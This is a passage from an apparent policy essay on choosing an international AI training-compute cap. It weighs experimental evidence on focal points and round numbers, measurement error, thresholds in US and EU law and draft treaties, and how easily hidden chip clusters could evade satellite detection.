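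Poor predictions contributed to the failures. *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014) reports that Indian players expected Americans to accept unequal splits as readily as other Indians did, and Americans expected Indians to play like Americans. The participants were trading cents with strangers, whereas diplomats would have months to learn what the other side considers normal. The experiment also concerned fairness rather than notation, so if the result carries over to China and the United States at all, it suggests that they might disagree more about whether an equal cap is the obvious starting point than about whether 10^26 is a round number.

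There is a little evidence on which numbers people choose when they need to match someone else. Abitbol (2009), in *An Experiment on Intercultural Tacit Coordination*, put versions of Schelling's questions to 199 people from 45 countries. When they had to match a partner on any positive number, only 8% wrote 1, compared with 40% of Schelling's respondents. The most common answer was 7, at 16%. Answers to the other questions were closer to Schelling's results. On the question about money, 26% named one million, compared with his 29%, and 83% chose equal division, compared with his 88%.

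That is mildly encouraging for powers of ten. Abitbol found little sign that answers varied between cultural groups, and telling participants that their partner came from another culture made no significant difference. But he recruited participants from the website of TED, which publishes talks in English, so they may have had more in common with each other than with most people in their own countries. The report was preliminary, and three-quarters of the participants did not name the most popular sum.

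### Coarse measurement and coarse limits

One argument for round limits is practical rather than psychological. If inspectors cannot measure training compute to within 20%, governments gain little by arguing over whether the cap should be 10^26 or 1.2 × 10^26. The argument is stronger when the measurement error is larger.

Developers can measure their own runs quite accurately. In a report for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give the example of Meta's Llama 3.1, for which the usual rule of thumb gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. A separate method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they achieved. Even when researchers had to guess some inputs, the two methods usually agreed, and they differed by a factor of two at most.

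An outsider with less information can make a much larger error. Chips training language models usually achieve between 20% and 60% of their peak speed. If an inspector knows only that a developer used 100 million H100-hours, and each chip's peak is 10^15 FLOP/s, the total could be anywhere from 7 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the developer might have used the faster 8-bit number format, the upper figure rises to 4.3 × 10^26, six times the lower one. Using Nvidia's advertised 8-bit peak speed could add a further error, because that figure is doubled by a shortcut that, as Clark notes, is generally no use in training.

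A sixfold range of error nearly justifies steps of ten, but it applies to inspectors with almost no access, and governments would be unlikely to accept a cap on that basis. If inspectors could see a site's records and rerun some of its jobs, as Scher and Thiergart propose, they could determine the number format and the achieved speed, which would bring the error closer to a factor of two.

Disagreements about what to count can make a far bigger difference. Read literally, a limit on floating-point operations would not cover a model trained with whole-number arithmetic. Parties could also disagree about which models' training to include. The research group Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind discuss distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Training DistilBERT, an early student model, took 3% of the compute used to train its teacher. Counting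 the teacher's training too would multiply the total by more than 30.

Other choices matter less, but they add up. Generating artificial training text for the model phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training budget. The EU's AI Act counts this compute, but President Biden's order did not. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one. The total is 10^26 FLOP, but they recommend counting only the largest model, which gives 10^25. They admit that developers could exploit this rule to hide compute.

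A coarser limit would not settle any of these disputes. If one government counts the teacher model and the other does not, they will disagree about compliance, whether the cap is 10^26 or 2 × 10^26. Once they share a counting rule, only ordinary measurement error remains.

That error does not require a round limit. An inspector whose estimates may be off by a factor of two has the same difficulty at 1.7 × 10^26 as at 10^26, and the margin of error that Erben and colleagues recommend could accompany either figure. The error does affect how far apart two caps must be for inspectors to reliably tell which one a developer has respected. If an estimate can be twice or half the true value, one cap needs to be about four times the other. A tenfold gap would be necessary only if estimates could be wrong by a factor of more than three in each direction.

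Heim and Koessler worry little about the exact method of measurement because training compute grows so fast that it doubles in only six months. This makes sense for a reporting threshold, which a growing developer will soon cross anyway. But a country that trained at twice an agreed cap could keep its advantage for as long as the agreement lasted, so governments would have good reason to care about differences much smaller than a factor of ten.

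The available evidence on measurement error supports spacing limits by factors of two to four better than by factors of ten. Negotiators could use a series such as 10^26, 3 × 10^26 and 10^27, which is still easy to remember and includes an option between the powers of ten. If one side wanted 10^26 and the other 10^27, imprecise measurement would not be a reason to reject 3 × 10^26 as a compromise.

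## Evidence on round numbers and on opposed interests

If imprecise measurement does not push negotiators towards a power of ten, the push would have to come from their expectations about each other. Economists have tested such expectations in laboratory games and looked for signs of them in market prices. People often choose an obvious option when both sides gain equally from accepting it, but much less often when one side would prefer something else.

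### Picking a number to match a partner

Schelling's survey was small and had no comparison group. In 1994 Mehta, Starmer and Sugden put similar questions to 178 people. Eighty-eight of them simply picked an answer, while the other 90 won money if they gave the same answer as an anonymous partner. Wang (2025), in *Coordination*, lists the most common answers:

| Question | Picking freely | Matching a partner |
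|---|---|---|
| Number | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) |
| Year | 1971 (8%) | 1990 (61%) |
| Date | 25 December (6%) | 25 December (44%) |
| Colour | Blue (39%) | Red (59%) |

When asked to name a year, many people who picked freely gave their birth year, while those trying to match a partner mostly gave the current year, according to the American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017). Those with a partner evidently set aside their own favourites and looked for an answer others would also find. Even so, if 40% of people write the number 1, two people chosen at random will both write it only 16% of the time.

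Later results for numbers are weaker. Gächter, Starmer and colleagues (2021), in *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant in solving pure coordination problems*, offered 308 officer trainees in the Swiss Army 30 francs for matching a partner, who was either a classmate or a stranger. In the first wave, the most common number was 1 among those paired with a classmate (23%) and 7 among those paired with a stranger (22%). Two trainees chosen at random would have named the same number less than 10% of the time. They matched far more often when naming a Swiss town, because 63% wrote Bern, the capital and the city where they were training.

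Training compute is probably more like the towns than the numbers. Engineers and officials already share a history of particular figures, so they would not be choosing from all possible numbers.

Experiments also support Schelling's point that an option works better as a focal point when there are few others like it. Bacharach and Michele Bernasconi showed people pictures of objects and asked them to try to pick the same object as a partner. Wang reports that 65% picked one of the rarer kind when there were six objects of one kind and eight of another, and that 94% picked the single object when there was one of one kind and 15 of another.

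But people can overlook a unique option when the alternatives are famous. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) paid students $5 for choosing the same item as a partner from a set of three. When the set contained two obscure American presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64% chose Tianjin. When Abraham Lincoln and George Washington replaced the obscure presidents, only 22% chose Tianjin, and the rest split between the presidents. A separate group was asked to pick the odd one out, and 80% named Tianjin, so the students could have spotted it. Similarly, even if 10^26 were the only power of ten within range, a well-known number nearby, such as the compute used to train a famous model, could draw some negotiators away from it.

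### Round numbers in real bargains

Buyers and sellers of houses have much more at stake than $5. Pope, Pope and Sydnor (2015), in *Focal points and bargaining in housing markets*, examined a large set of American home sales and found sharp spikes in final prices at round numbers, especially multiples of $50,000. They concluded that the pattern could not easily be explained by the parties rounding for convenience or by sellers asking round prices and getting them.

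Convenience is a poor explanation for spikes at such widely spaced prices. People who only wanted a round number could stop at the nearest thousand dollars, and $310,000 is about as easy to write on a contract as $300,000. If sales still cluster at $300,000, a more likely explanation is that one side refused to go beyond it and the other accepted it as a natural place to stop, as Schelling's account of concessions would predict.

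This is the best evidence that round numbers influence the outcome of serious bargaining, but the rounding changes prices fairly little. Moving a price to the nearest multiple of $50,000 changes it by at most $25,000, or about 8% of the price of a $300,000 house. Rounding to a power of ten can require a threefold change, and house sales are not evidence that bargainers would accept one that large.

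Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2015), in *Cheap Talk, Round Numbers, and the Economics of Negotiation*, studied asking prices rather than final prices. They collected 10.5 million eBay listings for collectibles such as coins, stamps and toys, with asking prices between $50 and $550, where the seller had invited offers. About 2.8 million listings received an offer, and the first offer averaged 63% of the asking price. Items listed at an exact multiple of $100 drew offers 5% to 8% lower than items at nearby prices, but the offers arrived 6 to 11 days sooner and the items were 3% to 5% more likely to sell.

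A revised version, *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (2016), reports offers that are 8% to 12% lower and a sale that is 15% to 25% more likely. These are probably the same results, expressed as relative changes instead of percentage points. About 20% of all listings sold, so an increase of three to five percentage points makes a sale 15% to 25% more likely. Likewise, taking five points off an average first offer of 63% lowers it by 8%.

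Backus and colleagues explain the pattern as a signal of willingness to bargain. Impatient sellers use round prices and accept less money in return for a quicker sale, while patient sellers use precise prices and wait. Sellers with round prices were more likely to accept an offer of a given size, and they made milder counteroffers when they refused. Round prices were common even among the most experienced sellers, so they are unlikely to be a beginner's mistake.

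Items with round prices might also have been worse in ways that the data did not record. To check this, the economists used British listings that also appeared on the American site, where eBay converted the prices into dollars. An item listed at £100 had a round price for British buyers but not for American buyers. The economists compared the two groups to separate the effect of the round number from the effect of the item's quality, and they still found that the round number had an effect.

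Backus and colleagues found a similar pattern in Illinois, where homes with round asking prices sold for less than nearby homes with precise ones. In *The Numbers Game*, a study of home sales across the United States, Mateen, Qian and colleagues associate a precise asking price, such as $351,432, with a well-informed seller and a higher final price. They associate a round price, such as $350,000, with an inexperienced or uninformed seller and more aggressive counteroffers. Backus and colleagues had rejected ignorance as the explanation on eBay, because sellers who were unsure of an item's value should have waited for more offers, but those with round prices sold sooner. Buyers bargain harder over a round asking price whether they take it as a sign of impatience or of ignorance.

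A government that proposed a round cap could therefore seem ready to concede. Both sides face this risk, since eBay buyers who opened with a round offer also got tougher replies. A government hoping to settle at 10^26 FLOP might do better to open with a precise figure. One that wanted a high cap could propose 2.3 × 10^26, with a technical paper justifying it, and one that wanted a low cap could propose a similarly precise figure below 10^26. This is compatible with the evidence from house sales, because a round number can be a weak opening offer but a good final figure.

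Round numbers might be a weaker signal in talks about compute. People on eBay can learn from millions of listings what a round price usually means, whereas governments have no earlier caps to learn from. Experts also routinely discuss compute in powers of ten, so a government that proposed one would reveal less about its patience than a seller who asks exactly $200.

### When the sides want different outcomes

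In 2008 Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich tested how well an obvious option works when it favours one side. The experiments in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* included a game in which pairs of anonymous students from the same class each chose X or Y and won money only if they matched. X is the more obvious choice. In one version both players received $5 for a match on either letter. In the others, a match on X paid one player $5 and the other a larger sum, and a match on Y reversed the amounts. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, give the results:

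| Payments for a match | Players who chose X | Chance that two random players match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

A difference of ten cents was enough to make these students match less than half the time, which is worse than if they had tossed coins. They tended to choose the letter that favoured their partner, apparently out of caution or generosity, and so failed to match. When the difference was $1 or $5, most chose the letter that favoured themselves.

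In *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* (2015), Parravano and Poulsen ran similar games with all the payments divided by ten or multiplied by three. Higher stakes led more people to choose the obvious label when interests coincided, but made no difference when they conflicted. The obvious option had only a small effect in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (2019), where Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues let players see only their own payoffs. Players acted on this information even though it could not help them coordinate. Governments that hide their limits from each other would be in a similar position.

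The main obstacle to coordination seems to be conflict over which option to choose, rather than unequal payoffs. Isoni and colleagues describe an experiment about a couple who have agreed to meet for pizza but not at which of two restaurants. She likes pizza more, so she gains more wherever they meet, but neither minds which restaurant they choose. Even when one player received 17 for a match and the other received 4, players matched more often in this game than when the two preferred different restaurants. They still matched less often than players with equal payoffs. By analogy, an American lead that survived under any cap would be a smaller obstacle to agreement than the two governments ranking the possible caps in opposite orders.

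Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, used a game that looks more like bargaining and got better results. Two players have bases on opposite sides of a grid, with discs worth money scattered between them. Each player claims discs without talking to the other, and if they claim the same disc, both get nothing. In some rounds, each player had one disc nearby. In others, both discs were equally far from both players. The table shows how much of the available money the players could expect to win:

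| Value of the two discs | One disc near each player | Both discs equally far |
|---|---|---|
| £5 and £5 | 84% | 47% |
| £6 and £5 | 65% | 49% |
| £8 and £3 | 51% | 46% |
| £10 and £1 | 37% | 35% |

Nearness still helped when one disc was worth more, but it helped less as the gap in value widened, and the difference in the last row is not statistically significant. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025) reports that a later experiment replicated the main findings. It also reports a new experiment, with 100 participants and 24 games, in which players who both claimed the same disc no longer lost their other discs, so a player could never lose by claiming everything. Yet in 20 of the games, at most half the players did so. Most of the others claimed a share that made the division as equal as possible, and players favoured the discs near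 them.

These experiments support Schelling's general idea better than they support the use of powers of ten as focal points. People may feel that a nearby disc is theirs, but nothing about 10^26 assigns any part of the gains to either country. In that respect, 10^26 is more like the letter X, for which the results were discouraging.

Players who can communicate pay even less attention to such cues. In a 2014 version of the disc game, they had 90 seconds to make and change their claims while watching the other player's. According to Isoni and colleagues, players tried first to leave no money unclaimed and then to divide it as equally as possible. The position of the discs mattered mainly when several divisions met those aims equally well, and then it influenced who got the larger share. The American Economic Association reports that in one such game, the player favoured by the layout earned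 10% more on average over 72 matches. If governments behave the same way, a power of ten would mainly break ties between caps they consider about equally good.

### Two reasonable answers at once

Negotiators may also find that two sensible principles lead to different numbers. Around 1980, the economist Alvin Roth and colleagues asked pairs of players to divide 100 lottery tickets, each giving its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize. The two players' prizes could differ in value. If Ann's prize is $20 and Bob's is $5, taking 50 tickets each gives them equal chances of winning, while 20 tickets for Ann and 80 for Bob gives them equal expected winnings of $4.

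When players knew only their own prize, they mostly split the tickets 50–50. When both players knew both prizes, they often moved towards equal expected winnings. This shift depended on what the player with the smaller prize knew, because someone like Bob can ask for more tickets only if he knows that Ann's prize is larger. In another version, the players knew the prizes' value in chips but not in money, and they tended to equalise their expected chips, so they seem to have looked for equality in whatever unit they could both see.

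People sometimes choose a round number between the amounts that two principles would give them. In a 1992 experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, also described by Isoni and colleagues, two players received four cards each from a pack of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10, and the players had to divide the money without talking. They could split it evenly or in proportion to the aces each held. Of the players who held three aces, 52% asked for half the money (£5) and 12% asked for the proportional share of £7.50. Another 24% asked for £6, a round number between the two.

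Negotiators would be doing something similar if they chose 10^26 because it was a round number between two more extreme proposals. But the compromise often failed in the experiment. Among players with one ace, 48% asked for £5, and anyone who demanded £6 when matched with one of these players got nothing.

### A leading state and a trailing state

Suppose a leading state wants a cap of 10^27 FLOP and a trailing state wants 10^25. Each writes down 10^25, 10^26 or 10^27 without knowing the other's choice, and they reach a treaty only if their choices match. Each state values its favourite cap at 3, the middle cap at 2, its rival's favourite at 1 and no treaty at 0. In the table, the leading state's payoff comes first.

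| | Trailing state writes 10^25 | Trailing state writes 10^26 | Trailing state writes 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading state writes 10^25** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Leading state writes 10^26** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Leading state writes 10^27** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

Each of the three matches is an equilibrium, meaning neither state could do better by changing only its own number. Standard game theory does not select one of them. There is also an equilibrium in which both states choose at random. The leading state then writes 10^27 six times in 11, 10^26 three times and 10^25 twice, and the trailing state does the reverse. They match only 27% of the time, and each has an average payoff of 0.55. Either state would do better with a match on the other's favourite, which gives it a payoff of 1.

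In this game, 10^26 has the advantages of being the middle option and the only one with equal payoffs. The equal outcome was also the most common choice in Jackson and Xing's experiment, which used a similar three-way game. But the payoffs here are invented, and real ones might favor 10^26 less. If the leading state thought a cap of 10^26 was worse than no treaty, it would not accept the cap just because it was the middle option.

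Removing the middle option leaves a choice between 10^25 and 10^27, with payoffs of 3 and 1. Russell Cooper and colleagues tested a game with the same ratio around 1990, using prizes of 600 and 200 lottery tickets. In the 165 plays for which Wang gives results, players failed to match 59% of the time, close to the 62.5% expected if both players choose at random with the equilibrium probabilities.

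Players did much better when only one of them could send a message before choosing, matching on the sender's favourite in 96% of plays. When both could send messages, they failed to match 42% of the time. Telling both players that one of them had moved first also helped, even though the second player could not see the move. They then matched on the first player's favourite 62% of the time. A government that announced its number early might gain a similar advantage if its rival didn't announce a different one, but the rival almost certainly would.

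If both states did announce their numbers, they could agree to split the difference in either of the two ways mentioned earlier:

Ordinary scale: (10^25 + 10^27) ÷ 2 = 5.05 × 10^26 FLOP

Logarithmic scale: 10^((25 + 27) ÷ 2) = 10^26 FLOP

If the states agree to meet halfway between these two proposals, the cap depends on whether they average the compute figures themselves or their exponents. The ordinary average is about five times the logarithmic one, a difference equal to about 14 months of growth if training compute grows fourfold a year. If each state's payoff changes linearly with the exponent, the ordinary average gives the leading state a payoff of 2.7 and the trailing state 1.3.

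The trailing state would have another reason to object to the ordinary average, which almost ignores the lower proposal. If the trailing state lowered its demand tenfold to 10^24, the average would fall by less than 1%, whereas the leading state could almost double the average by doubling its own demand to 2 × 10^27. Averaging on the logarithmic scale gives the two states equal influence, because doubling either proposal has the same effect, but both could still exaggerate their opening demands.

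Each state could offer a technical argument for the scale it prefers. The trailing state could point out that engineers plot training compute on logarithmic axes, and that models tend to improve steadily each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor, rather than each time a fixed amount is added. The leading state could reply that the chips, electricity and money needed for training rise in direct proportion to compute, so the ordinary scale better measures what it would give up.

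Roth's results suggest that the scale both sides see in the data would have an advantage, which for compute is usually the logarithmic scale. But this extrapolates a long way from experiments with chips and lottery tickets. The card game provides no evidence for either scale, because halfway between £5 and £7.50 is £6.25 on an ordinary scale and £6.12 on a logarithmic one, and both round to the £6 that players asked for. None of these experiments had a gap wide enough for the choice of scale to matter.

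The logarithmic midpoint of two powers of ten is itself a power of ten only when their exponents differ by an even number. The midpoint of 10^25 and 10^27 is 10^26, but if the leading state opened at 10^28 instead of 10^27, the midpoint would be about 3.2 × 10^26.

### Students and house buyers as stand-ins for governments

Unlike most of the laboratory players, governments could talk, so they would be unlikely to choose different numbers by accident. They would be more likely to fail because each side held out for the number it preferred. Similarly, in many pairs in the 90-second disc game, both players claimed the same valuable disc until one gave way just before the end. Real talks, however, seldom have a fixed deadline.

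Governments also make decisions in groups. Isoni and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng in which pairs deciding together chose the obvious option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs were nearly equal. This is mildly encouraging, but two students who share a prize have the same aim, while a government's foreign ministry, army and industry department may want quite different caps.

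On eBay, experience did not stop sellers from using round prices. Expert advisers could still make a round number less likely if they gave their governments good reasons to prefer a precise one. Experts on compute have no such reasons, so they would probably help their governments rule out very high and very low caps and leave them to choose within the remaining range.

A house buyer who dislikes the price can look for another house, and both sides can check what similar homes have sold for. Two rival powers negotiating a compute cap have no alternative partner and no earlier caps to compare. The lack of comparisons should make them rely more on obvious numbers, but each side may also hold out for longer because it knows the other cannot go elsewhere.

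Sugden suggested to the American Economic Association that focal points can operate between superpowers. The United States may have stayed out of Hungary in 1956, and the Soviet Union may have backed down over Cuba in 1962, because each tacitly accepted the other's sphere of influence. This is an interpretation of two crises rather than a test, and spheres of influence rest on proximity more than on numbers.

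The size of the remaining disagreement probably matters more than whether the bargainers are students or diplomats. If two governments had already narrowed their positions to 9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, they would be like the parties to a nearly complete house sale, and 10^26 would be a good guess for the final cap. If they were still at 10^25 and 10^27, each would lose much more by conceding, and the experiments on opposed interests suggest that the roundness of 10^26 would do little to help them agree.

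## Which power of ten: the figures in laws and draft treaties

Nearly all the legislators and treaty drafters who have had to choose a compute figure chose a power of ten, which suggests that negotiators would at least start with one. But the figures vary. The best-known laws use 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and the bans in draft treaties range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

### Figures in law

President Biden's 2023 executive order set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the order also required reports from companies that rented out computing clusters with fast internal networks and a speed above 10^20 operations per second.

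These figures were meant to be temporary, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that the order gave the commerce secretary 90 days to define the technical conditions for reporting. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then other American rules had adopted 10^26. The AI Diffusion Framework, export controls from the last days of the Biden administration, placed requirements on models above 10^26 FLOP, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports. The Trump administration dropped the framework a few months later.

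In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes fine-tuning, which Heim and Koessler had recommended leaving out. New York's legislature also used 10^26 in the RAISE Act, which it passed in 2025.

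The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Heim and Koessler explain that the developer can try to show that the model does not, and that the European Commission can change the figure without a new act of parliament. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26, which would match the American figure, and to review it regularly.

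China's position is less clear. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists a draft Chinese AI law among the measures that tie regulation to training compute, but gives no Chinese figure. ABC News reported in 2024 that the Chinese government had looked at using computing power to decide which systems need safeguards. If China has no official figure, its negotiators would have no competing number to defend against 10^26, but they would also have no domestic rule to cite when they had to persuade their own leaders that 10^26 was sensible.

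### Why 10^26 in America and 10^25 in Europe

The White House does not seem to have explained publicly why it chose 10^26. The same number appears in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal for regulating the most capable models. A version dated about a week after the order suggests exempting models trained with fewer than "(say) 1E26 FLOP", so that small and academic developers could be certain the rules did not apply to them. A footnote estimates that the computing for such a model would cost nearly $100 million or more. The word "say" suggests that the number was meant as an approximation.

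Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored SB 1047, gave a clearer reason for 10^26 in a letter that ABC News quotes. He argued that the threshold would spare many existing models from safety testing, because the evidence showed they could not cause critical harm. Like the White House, he regarded the figure as temporary.

Heim and Koessler say the American and European figures differ because the two governments wanted to cover different models. Writing in mid-2024, they placed frontier models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The American order applied only to models above that range, which were the hardest to predict, and no developer had officially reported one. The EU wanted to cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so its threshold had to be low enough to include some existing models.

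Estimates of models' training compute suggest how the thresholds came to be round numbers. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.5. Wiener wanted to leave out both models, which required a threshold above 5 × 10^25, and the next power of ten up is 10^26. To include GPT-4, the EU needed a threshold below 2.2 × 10^25, and the next power of ten down is 10^25. On this reading, the Americans and the Europeans looked at the same generation of models and rounded in opposite directions. This is a reconstruction, but it fits the reasons given by Wiener and in the AI Act. Thresholds of 7 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 would have had the same effect on these two models.

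*Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the American figure of 10^26 arbitrary and points out that it missed every model then in existence, including some that people could already use to do harm. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer turned out to require a model of that size. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued that there was no clear scientific support for using such thresholds to measure risk.

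The criticism is fair for the exact value, but the exponent is less arbitrary because changing it by one changes who has to comply. In his 2024 comparison, Clark estimated that a training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $10.4 million and one of 10^26 FLOP about $104 million. He thought very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but many companies had spent more than $10 million, probably including the French developer Mistral. He therefore predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, and two had passed 10^26.

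Clark's figures also give no reason to choose one power of ten over another for its round dollar cost. If 10^26 FLOP cost about $100 million, then 10^25 cost about $10 million and 10^24 about $1 million, which are equally round. If $100 million stands out more, it is probably because Californian lawmakers wrote it into SB 1047 next to 10^26.

Experts use the exponents as shorthand for policies. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reduces Heim and Koessler's ranges to single figures, with 10^24 for a threshold below the frontier, 10^25 for one at the frontier and 10^26 for one above it. The 10^24 threshold is the most cautious but may burden harmless models, while the 10^26 threshold catches only models whose abilities are hard to foresee. This shorthand would help two negotiators understand each other quickly and make a limit easy to propose. It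 would not make the limit easier to accept, because each would take the other's exponent as a position on how much to restrict AI development.

### Bans in draft treaties

Draft treaties are a closer guide to a training cap than laws that require reports, because a cap forbids training above a limit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that four specify compute limits. One of the four, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a full draft treaty for an agreement led by the United States and China. Another, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), describes a design for a "pause button" for large training runs. The other two are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti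 and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. The table adds an earlier draft treaty that Miotti helped to write in 2023.

| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Licensing or monitoring above (FLOP) | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's 2023 draft treaty | 10^24 | 10^21 | 1,000 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 100 |
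| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 100 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 100 |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is the least certain. Koopmanschap and Barten list that paper's 10^25 figure as a ban, and Koopmanschap worked on both papers. But when Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss thresholds, they describe 10^25 as an "initial ceiling" that regulatory proposals often cite and that would trigger closer scrutiny. That sounds more like a reporting threshold than a ban.

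Every figure in the table is a power of ten, as are the further limits that Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre place on the speed of computing clusters, which range from 10^17 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Similarly, most answers to Schelling's question about money were powers of ten, but not the same one. The evidence is weakened because the proposals are not independent. Miotti worked on two of them, and the authors read one another's work. They also were not trying to match a rival's choice. The table therefore shows that the experts who would advise negotiators habitually use powers of ten, but not that rivals would converge on the same one.

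The highest ban is a thousand times the lowest, a gap that training compute growing fourfold a year would cover in about five years. Miotti's own proposals changed by the same factor between 2023 and 2025. The two bans at 10^24 also differ slightly, because the 2023 draft counts operations on 32-bit numbers, while Scher and colleagues count the equivalent operations on 16-bit numbers or the total in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher.

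Scher and colleagues' limit on unmonitored chips is an exception to the pattern. They would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites, and they suggest that officials might later reduce this to eight. Manufacturers commonly sell H100s in servers of eight, so 16 chips fill two servers. When they counted chips instead of operations, Scher and colleagues chose a number that suited the hardware rather than a power of ten. This supports the earlier point that a power of ten will stand out only if negotiators first agree to count operations.

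### MIRI's reasons for 10^24

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the most detailed public account of how anyone chose a cap.

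Nobody knows how much compute a developer would need to create a superintelligence, and scaling laws are of limited help, partly because they assume that algorithms and training data stay the same. MIRI therefore concludes that governments should be cautious, like a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead. It does not think current frontier models are dangerous in the relevant sense, but it thinks they may be close to some worrying abilities, such as automating AI research, so it sets the cap well below their training compute. Its figure of 10^24 FLOP is less than the training compute of two fairly capable models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24).

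Algorithmic progress is a further reason for a low cap. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, and suspects the true rate is faster. It imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after it wrote. At threefold a year, a model trained then with 10^24 FLOP would be about as capable as one trained with 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI was writing, which is roughly the level of DeepSeek-R1 or somewhat above.

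MIRI accepts that a low cap is harder to police but gave this little weight. Inspectors are much more likely to notice 100,000 chips working on a run of 10^26 FLOP than 1,000 chips working on one of 10^24. MIRI's main safeguard is the limit of 16 unmonitored H100s, which would take about 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The same chips could reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but MIRI thought that threshold was high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

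MIRI acknowledges that too low a cap would deprive the world of useful AI, and its draft lets officials make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. People could also keep using models that already exist, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Because many such models are freely available and governments could not recall them, Scher and colleagues add a separate ban on retraining them with more than 10^23 FLOP.

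These reasons do not include salience or roundness, and none of them requires exactly 10^24. Under a cap of 5 × 10^23, the 16 chips would need one year instead of two, and under a cap of 2 × 10^24 they would need four. Both caps are below DeepSeek-R1's compute and well above what a hobbyist would use. MIRI says it is not tied to its thresholds. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes many of its numbers as best guesses. The authors seem to have used their arguments to narrow the choice to a range, then picked the power of ten in that range without comment.

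That first number could be hard to change. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could adjust the cap immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. A longer change would need approval from a council made up at first of the United States and China, either of which could veto it. A government that disliked 10^24 would therefore have good reason to oppose it at the start, even though the draft allows later revision.

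### How detection pulls the other way

A government more worried about cheating than MIRI is would probably prefer a higher cap. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the cap falls. They think satellites can reliably spot data centres with at least 10,000 H100s by their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 has the same sort of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 would fit in a 12-metre container. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure comes from a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

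The table shows how long training at secret sites would take to exceed each cap. It extends Scher and colleagues' assumptions that each H100 uses 8-bit numbers and achieves half its peak speed.

| Cap (FLOP) | 16 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 years | 28 hours |
| 10^25 | 20 years | 12 days |
| 10^26 | 200 years | 4 months |
| 10^27 | 2,000 years | 3 years |

A secret site just too small for satellites to identify could exceed MIRI's cap in little more than a day, but it would need about four months to exceed a cap of 10^26. During those months, an employee might reveal the site or an inspector might find it by chance. The advantage of the higher cap shrinks if a state actively hides its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of up to 100,000 H100s, which could reach 10^26 in 12 days.

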